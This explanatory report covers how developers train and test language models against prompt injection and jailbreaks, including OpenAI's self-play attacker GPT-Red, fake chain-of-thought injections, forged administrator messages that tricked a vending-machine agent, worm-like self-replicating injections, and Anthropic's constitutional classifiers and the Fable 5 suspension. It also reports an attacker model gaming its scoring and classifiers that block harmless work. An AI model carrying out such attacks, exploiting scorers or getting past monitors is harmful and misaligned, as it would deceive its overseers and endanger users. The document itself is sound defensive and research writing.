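Suppose the bookshop's developer collects 50 conversations in which customers used a game to find out how a novel ends, and rewards the model for not revealing the ending. The game will soon stop working. But the model can earn the reward either by learning to protect endings or by learning to recognise the game, which is probably easier. A customer who asks for the ending as a poem may still get it. Claude v1.3 had this weakness in 2023, when it resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but other attacks worked.

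*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in current training. Developers have too few attacks from red-teamers and real incidents, so models quickly learn the patterns in those attacks but remain vulnerable to attackers who change their methods. Even a large collection can be narrow, as Anthropic's was in 2022, when a small group of workers wrote most of the attacks.

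*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed using one language model to test another in order to produce more attacks. Researchers who took up the idea either instructed an existing model to write attacks or trained an attacker for a few narrow goals, but the attacks still lacked variety. In 2024 OpenAI found that a more capable model could help by generating goals for the attacker, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car, and by evaluating how varied the attacks were.

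### Ranking instructions by source

Before developers can train a model to resist prompt injection, they need a rule for which instructions it should follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) sets out OpenAI's rule, which ranks text by its source. System messages rank highest, followed by the product developer's instructions, the user's messages, and finally anything a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

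In the bookshop, the shop's rule against giving away endings outranks a customer's request for one, even if the customer claims to be the manager. The customer's request for a summary of reviews outranks the instruction that the novelist hid on his website. The assistant can still use his page as information about the book, but it should not treat the hidden instruction as a reason to recommend the book.

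The hierarchy helps only if the model correctly recognises where a piece of text came from. Modern models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An early version of GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI later used to train GPT-5.6, wrote text for a search result that looked like the target's own chain of thought. The text included an invented policy of sending private data elsewhere. The target treated the text as its own earlier reasoning and sent the simulated data.

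OpenAI calls this a "fake chain-of-thought" attack. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered it independently and described it in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). GPT-5.1 had learned the instruction hierarchy, but these attacks still worked on it about 95% of the time.

### Attackers and defenders that learn together

Developers have usually trained attackers and defenders in turns. The attackers look for weaknesses in a finished model, then the developer trains a new version on what they found. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that each side then becomes too specialised in beating an outdated opponent. They instead used self-play, in which a single model alternated between writing attacks and responding to them, and learned from both roles at once. An attacker they trained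 against an unchanging defender gradually settled on a few kinds of attack, while the self-play attacks stayed more varied.

They also prove that if such a contest reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender would respond safely to every possible input. The proof assumes a scoring model that rates each exchange from −1 to 1, with negative scores for harmful responses and 0 for a plain refusal. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. The defender could always get 0 by refusing everything, so its score at equilibrium must be at least 0. The attacker cannot lower that score by switching to a different prompt, so no prompt can produce a harmful response, which would score below 0.

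This guarantee relies on the scoring model to judge what is safe, and scoring models make mistakes. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real training may not reach the equilibrium. A model that refused every request would satisfy the theorem but would be useless. The researchers therefore included harmless requests that look harmful, and rewarded the defender for answering those as well as for refusing the harmful ones.

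### A round of GPT-Red's training

On 15 July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model that learned to attack other models through self-play. It started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and his co-authors call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders cannot use its skills.

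The researchers built most of the exercises from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email and writing code. They let GPT-Red insert an attack while another model, the defender, was working on the task. A round has seven steps:

1. The training software picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place for the attack, usually the response from a tool, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as deleting files or sending a secret key to an outside address. It also supplies some background, such as the user's latest message.
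3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits a final version. The software discards the practice attempts.
4. Automated checks determine whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The software inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The software scores both models, usually by checking whether GPT-Red achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
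7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely.

GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool response or a small set of unimportant files. If the bookshop's assistant were summarising reviews, GPT-Red could rewrite one review page but not the shop's instructions or the customer's question. In a coding task, it could alter a downloaded report but not the user's file of standing instructions for the assistant. In exercises that use images, it might have to produce a realistic receipt containing a malicious web address.

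The practice in step 3 lets GPT-Red write a draft, see how the defender responds and edit the draft, much as a human red-teamer would. It can also write a program that tests many variations at once. The researchers compared revising attacks with making the same number of separate attempts, using a different attacker that they had not trained for the purpose. Revising worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts.

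GPT-Red sometimes gets a full record of what the defender did after an attack, and often the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text it wrote. Outside attackers rarely have such detailed information, but they can choose where to attack and may control several web pages or files at once.

### Rewards and invalid attacks

The rewards depend on the kind of attack. With indirect injection, the defender earns a reward only if it ignores the injected instructions and still finishes the user's task. It earns nothing if it stops work because it sees something suspicious, which discourages needless refusals. GPT-Red also earns nothing from that round unless it achieved its goal. Both sides can therefore lose the same round, which cannot happen in the game Liu and colleagues' proof covers, where one side's loss is always the other's gain.

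Direct injections often have simpler rules, such as never revealing a PIN, and a program can check whether the defender broke them. For jailbreaks, a judge compares the defender's answer with the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to elicit an answer as close to that one as it can, while the defender tries to refuse or give a safe answer.

An attacker that learns from rewards will also learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one exercise, the defender had to avoid symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Training a model on this result might teach it to avoid Chinese. Wallace and colleagues write that their attackers often used ambiguities like this. OpenAI improved the scoring for the tests it added to GPT-5.6's system card in August, to remove ambiguities and make the scoring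 harder to exploit.

OpenAI also checks for invalid attacks, because GPT-Red could "win" by changing something no real attacker controls, or by replacing a document so completely that the defender could no longer do its task. Ordinary programs and language models together reject such attacks. Some exercises also limit the length of an attack or require it to match the format of a normal tool response. For jailbreaks, the checks reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have, and attacks that already contain the harmful information and only ask for a translation.

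### Why GPT-Red needs several defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often repeated one narrow kind of attack because it kept working. The defender then saw little variety, which is also a problem with small collections of attacks written by people.

Training the defender too helps, because it eventually resists the attacker's favourite attack and the attacker has to find another. In the researchers' training records, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found a new one. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the model it had practised on but did worse against others.

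Using several defenders makes the attacks more varied, because models with different strengths have different weaknesses. The researchers trained one attacker against nine fixed models, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed on at least some of them. The attacker had learned to examine each model and adapt, instead of relying on one attack for all of them.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

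*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which people attacked AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. The co-authors include staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI rebuilt the contest's scenarios on its own systems, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against the same target, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red, which had not trained on these scenarios, succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026).

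Part of this lead came from practising on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could test its drafts first, though still not as well as GPT-Red. The researchers caution that people may find kinds of attack or scenarios that GPT-Red would not consider. A test with scenarios chosen in advance gives people little opportunity to do that.

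OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent called Vendy. Andon Labs built the agent, which talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The attack included forged details that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

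OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested at the time of its announcement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends that application code check each tool call against the logged-in user's permissions. A customer who pretended to be an administrator in the chat would then be unable to change a price.

In another test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios it had not seen before. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training did about as well on the easier scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red continued to advance on the harder ones. Three runs per attacker are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that GPT-Red learned more from its training than a set of familiar tricks.

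### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks alongside the model's usual tasks. It had used earlier versions of GPT-Red on several previous models. Resistance improved most against the fake chain-of-thought attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series. The researchers' paper gives slightly different figures, equivalent to a fall from 94.8% to 4.1%.

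GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many ways besides their exposure to GPT-Red, so comparing them cannot by itself show what caused the improvement. A controlled experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: one that wrote attacks without learning, one that could also revise its attacks by testing them on the model, and one that learned through self-play. The model improved fastest and ended up most robust when trained against the self-play attacker.

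OpenAI's main results for GPT-5.6 vary widely from test to test:

| Attacks used in the test | Share that succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red, counting every attempt | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red, counting every attempt | 3.77% |
| Human attacks from the contest, repeated unchanged | 0% |
| Known injections through search and other tools | 9.0% |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks held back from training | 11% to just under 50% |

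The 0.05% and the figures in the last row measure different things, so they don't conflict. OpenAI calculated the 0.05% by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of times GPT-Red queried the defender, so every failed attempt lowered the rate. The attacks were also direct injections, in which a user's message conflicted with higher-ranking instructions, and the exercises were similar to those used in training.

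The last row covers indirect injections that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. For one of these tests, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's strong attacks by how often they worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and excluded coding agents from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in its best one.

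The choice of attacks strongly affects a model's test score. Suppose GPT-Red makes 10,000 attempts against an older model and 100 of them succeed. A test made from the 50 strongest attacks leaves out all 9,900 failed attempts. A new model that resists 30 of those 50 attacks will score only 60%, even if it would resist nearly all of the other attempts.

GPT-5.6 apparently learned to resist more than the attacks it had seen. The best evidence is the last row, where it resisted most attacks of kinds that OpenAI had kept out of its training. But its failure rate reached almost half on the hardest tests, so the training carried over only partly. Some of those failures may come from flaws in the tests, since the researchers note that wrong labels and ambiguous tasks can make a perfect score impossible.

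The human attacks from the contest show why old attacks are a weak test. None of them worked on GPT-5.6, although the scoring program wrongly counted one as a success. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenarios, 3.77% of its attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* makes the same point and describes the result as similar to that of Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5.

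The two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had slightly lower rates than Sol in this test, at 3.32% and 2.94%. One possible explanation is that a less capable model sometimes fails to carry out an injected instruction it would otherwise obey. On the known injections through search and other tools, Terra did better than Sol but Luna did slightly worse, so size does not clearly determine how well these models resist injections.

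OpenAI's older test of injections through connected apps is now too easy to show differences between its recent models. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of the attacks, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the updated Sol released in August each resisted 100.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). These scores alone don't show that the problem is solved.

### Refusals, capabilities and independent evidence

A model can become harder to attack by refusing more requests or by losing abilities that an attacker could misuse. OpenAI says it tested for both and found "all normal capabilities" unaffected. This is plausible for indirect injections, because OpenAI rewarded defenders for finishing their tasks. But users have to rely on OpenAI's statement about needless refusals, because the announcement gives no figures for them and the researchers' paper mentions a test without reporting its results.

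The same is true of most of the evidence on GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI trained the attacker, chose the exercises and scored the answers. Outsiders cannot repeat its main tests because they have no access to GPT-Red. Some of the material came from elsewhere, including the contest attacks and a set of injections from an online game called Tensor Trust, but OpenAI ran those tests too. TechRepublic argues that independent testing is still needed to show how well the results apply to other products. FAR.AI independently searched for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol and found none, but it did not test hidden instructions in tool responses.

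OpenAI's tests left out protections in the surrounding system, so they could also make the finished product look weaker than it is. For example, if a company requires a person to approve payments, that person may reject a payment that an injected instruction caused the model to request. The success rates therefore do not estimate how often attackers will cause damage.

### What GPT-Red has practised less

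In its tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI let GPT-Red control only a single message in its final attack. Real attackers might split an injection across several documents, none of which looks suspicious on its own. They might also try to make an injection spread from one agent to another. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red found attacks that spread this way in simulations, which OpenAI disclosed in September. Agents copied the malicious instructions into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm copies itself.

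OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations and plans to train future models against copying injections into emails or files. Outside commentators also want companies to limit which agents can write them, since an agent without that access could not do this copying.

GPT-Red had less training with images, with attacks that unfold over several messages, and with jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The system card suggests that this mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol improved greatly against the prompt injections that GPT-Red practised most, but it did only about as well as GPT-5.5 when OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks that adapt and escalate during a conversation. OpenAI considers the jailbreak results provisional because it is still changing the test, but these results don't suggest that resistance to prompt injection carries over to jailbreaks.

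Resisting prompt injections and resisting jailbreaks require different judgements from the model. To resist an injection, the model mostly has to recognise that an instruction comes from someone without the authority to give it. A jailbreak often comes from the user, whose instructions the model should normally follow, so the model has to recognise that the content itself is harmful. We can therefore infer little from GPT-Red's results about universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. OpenAI ran its jailbreak test without the released product's classifiers and other safeguards, which it says make jailbreaking much more difficult.

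## Blocking attacks with classifiers: the Claude Fable 5 case

Adversarial training changes the model itself, so after each round the developer has to check that everything else the model does still works. A developer can retrain and replace a classifier without changing the model it protects. In June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, and the model was back in use less than three weeks later. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, a common side effect of this kind of fix.

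### How developers build a classifier

A developer could train a classifier by collecting real attacks and labelling them by hand, but this is slow. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the faster method that Anthropic uses. It begins with a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that lists which kinds of content the classifier should allow and which it should block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted ones. The training then takes four steps:

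1. A language model with no training in refusing writes requests that cover the categories in the constitution, along with answers to them.
2. Language models translate and rephrase these examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms.
3. Another model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new attacks, which join the training data.
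4. Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary harmless requests and trains a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

When a new attack appears, or a rule turns out to be too broad, Anthropic can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Sharma and colleagues adapted their classifiers this way during development, without collecting data by hand. They had also tried training the main model on successful attacks, but the training did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code.

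The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other monitored the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore see an answer as it was written, but a single mistaken estimate could cut off a harmless one.

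### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more people who meant no harm. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. For example, on longer conversations from a public collection, the share of harmless requests that were blocked could rise by at most half a percentage point.

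Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a classifier blocks can be harmless even if it wrongly blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful and that the classifier detects 99% of them. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Better detection would hardly raise the share of blocked requests that are harmful, because the classifier already misses only one harmful request. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for even half of the blocked requests to be harmful. The developer could lower the rate part of the way by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more harmful requests. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it might detect only 90% of them. It would then block about 500 harmless requests instead of 5,000,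 but let through ten harmful ones instead of one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm someone could do with those ten answers.

The false positives also mostly affect people whose work resembles the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers affected refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry. This is hard to see in an average over all traffic, because most users never ask about chemistry.

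### Anthropic's classifiers of 2025

Anthropic tested a prototype in a bug bounty on HackerOne, inviting 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a technique that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

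One report seemed at first to show a successful attack, but Anthropic traced the result to a mistake in how it had connected the system, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The judges at DEF CON had found a similar mistake in their own set-up the year before.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which would be some 440,000 requests in the example above. Nobody could have sold a product that refused so much, but the test showed how much a classifier could stop when its developer paid little attention to false positives.

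To make a more practical version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. These classifiers cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computation needed by 23.7% and the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals represents only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and it applies to classifiers for chemical weapons alone. When the researchers used the improved method for the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

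In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system protected by the improved classifiers, which the bounty hunters had not attacked. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the test. The system held for five days, but on the last two days four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

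Anthropic points out that participants could check each answer with an automated grader, which a real attacker would not have. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after noticing an attack. Both points are fair, but an attack that nobody notices would not lead to an update.

### The successor of 2026

The older design was weak because each classifier saw only part of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who spread a harmful request across innocent-looking material, and others who got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the question. Such attacks can make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another cut it to 49%. The researchers worried about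 this gap because it suggests that someone could find an attack that weakens the model even less.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing power to run. To reduce this, they put a less demanding classifier in front of it to check every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones. This first stage can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because an alarm only triggers a second check.

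In the final version, the first stage is a probe. As a language model generates text, it computes numbers called activations at every layer. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Averaging its scores over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering it.

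If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores before deciding:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The pair catches more attacks than either does alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on to the second classifier.

The researchers compared four systems. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

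| System | Computing cost compared with the older design | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

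The clearest result is the reduction in compute. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% in 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% the older design refused when they ran it themselves. They compare their result with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it.

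The evidence on robustness is even weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and found one serious jailbreak, which was not universal. At the previous version's rate, we would expect about 1.7 in that many attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated attack that could defeat classifiers of this type.

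### The monitors around GPT-5.6

OpenAI also checks its model's activations and passes suspicious exchanges on for closer inspection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers that protect against help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks, in addition to the model's own safety training:

- Activation classifiers monitor the internal state of the two larger models, Sol and Terra, in higher-risk uses. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.
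- A fast topic classifier picks out conversations that touch on the protected subjects. It covers all three models, including the small one, Luna.
- A safety reasoner, a language model trained for this job, compares the selected conversations with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks high-risk answers.
- Account monitoring looks for patterns across conversations, such as repeated attempts to combine several software flaws into one attack. OpenAI may then review the account, restrict it or ban it.

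The activation classifiers have to be trained separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. This makes them somewhat less convenient to reuse than classifiers that only read text.

OpenAI tested the monitors on a deliberately difficult set of examples, drawn from real traffic and artificial cases. The monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity examples. The share of high-risk cybersecurity content they miss may be lower in ordinary use.

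OpenAI is less worried about its monitors missing a single harmful request because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Suppose each harmful request independently has a 20% chance of getting past the monitors. The chance that ten in a row get through is then about one in ten million. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, since a technique that gets one request through will probably work on the next. OpenAI therefore concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks and gives lower priority to those that work on a single task.

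The company says its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. It acknowledges that they also block some requests from harmless users, who can retry them on a less capable model. Vetted security researchers and biologists can apply for access with fewer restrictions.

### Fable 5's large safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safeguards had to stop users from accessing abilities that the model still had.

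In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It also gave the classifiers a wider safety margin than any earlier model had. This margin is the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

The bookshop's assistant could have a safety margin too, such as refusing to discuss the last five chapters of a detective story when only the final chapter names the murderer. A customer who tricks it into describing the first of those five chapters has bypassed the rule but still doesn't know who the murderer is. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it obtains only content within the safety margin.

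When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model handles it instead. At launch, this happened with almost all questions about biology. In its launch post, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and promised to reduce false positives. Users complained that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

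One safeguard drew criticism because it limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company then apologised and made the restriction visible, but warned that false positives might increase while it refined its classifiers.

### The report and the suspension

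Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify security flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it sent Anthropic an export-control directive, an order restricting who may receive a technology.

The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison that it received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Willison, who was running a script to check his own access every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

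Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Caution was reasonable. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5, and someone had found a gap in those safeguards by the third day after release. A government that did not yet know how large the gap was might have wanted to stop access before investigating.

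Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist, thought the researchers had not bypassed anything. Anthropic had sent her the report for her opinion, and she said it was not paying her. By her account, the researchers used code with known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned the output into test scripts through several manual steps. She argued that defenders do this work every day, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Willison agreed, and worried that officials might ban any model that could help people secure their code.

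Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Willison quotes an Axios article in which an unnamed source suggests that the dispute might end with a change of attitude. These reports don't establish why the government acted, but they suggest that the directive may not have been a purely technical judgement of the jailbreak's severity.

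### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Such a jailbreak would rank lowest on the severity scale that Anthropic proposed that summer.

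The company trained a new classifier anyway to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the system now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest, the information produced may be too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for variations on it. Anthropic writes that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it comes without test results.

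On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and opened its HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5.

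The new classifier immediately flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted a problem like this. Programmers routinely ask models to repair faulty code, and a classifier cannot easily tell whether the person asking owns the code or wants to attack it. The new classifier did help to get Fable 5 back into use, but if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were sound, it added little protection against attackers, who could use those models instead.

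### What happened to the false positives

Anthropic dealt with biology first. On 7 August it announced that it had rewritten the rules for its biology classifier, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained it on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests the system switched to a weaker model about 85% less often on biology-related questions. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, help students and support doctors with more of their clinical work. It still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less than other users.

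The cybersecurity safeguards changed in September with the release of Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says people using Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Part of this reduction comes from a rule change that allows the model to search for software vulnerabilities. A classifier with fewer things to block will interrupt people less often, even if it makes the same number of mistakes.

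In June, the government restricted Fable 5 over a technique that mainly got it to identify vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, users could ask its successor to do this directly. Anthropic still blocks the new model from developing exploits, which Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in one case. Anthropic says its own tests and those of outside organisations found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of the new safeguards.

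Anthropic reported both improvements as relative figures and did not publish the false-positive rates in these announcements. A 60% reduction would cut the 5,000 blocked requests in the earlier example to 2,000, but we don't know how many harmless requests Fable 5 was blocking. The cybersecurity improvement is also measured against Fable 5's previous safeguards, which presumably included the stricter classifier from July. Some of the improvement may therefore only reverse July's increase in blocked requests, and the improvement for programmers since launch week may be smaller than the figure suggests.

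Fable 5.1 still redirects requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to weaker models. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's verification programme to use models with fewer restrictions, and the company plans to add Mythos-class models to the programme.

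## Retesting after a fix: government institutes and OpenAI's safeguards

A thorough retest should show that the reported attack now fails, that close variants also fail, and that the testers examined the version people use. Blocking the technique in Amazon's report, as Anthropic's new classifier did, meets only the first requirement.

Suppose a customer gets the bookshop's assistant to reveal endings by asking for them as a poem, and the developer trains it to refuse. A tester would first repeat the original request, then ask for a limerick, a song and a poem in French, because a model that has only learned to refuse requests containing the word "poem" may still answer some of those. Finally, the tester would try the version customers use, in case the developer fixed only a test copy.

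The number of repeats needed depends on how often the attack used to work. If it worked half the time, ten failures in a row would happen only about 0.1% of the time without a fix, so seeing them is good evidence that the fix worked. If it worked one time in ten, ten failures in a row would happen about 35% of the time without a fix, and the tester would need 29 in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

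Developers can repeat a reported attack themselves, but outsiders are often better at finding variants because they did not design the fix. Outsiders can check the final version only if the developer gives them access. CAISI and UK AISI have both tested OpenAI's products in this way, and OpenAI has described several rounds of the testing.

### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can use a computer to carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI got early access, learned how the system worked, and later attacked the released product. CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to.

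CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to attackers. It then bypassed them by combining the vulnerabilities with a prompt injection that took control of the agent. The complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent to help find the vulnerabilities.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It could probably act that quickly because the attack relied on ordinary software flaws, which it could repair without making the model immune to prompt injection. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether CAISI repeated the attack afterwards.

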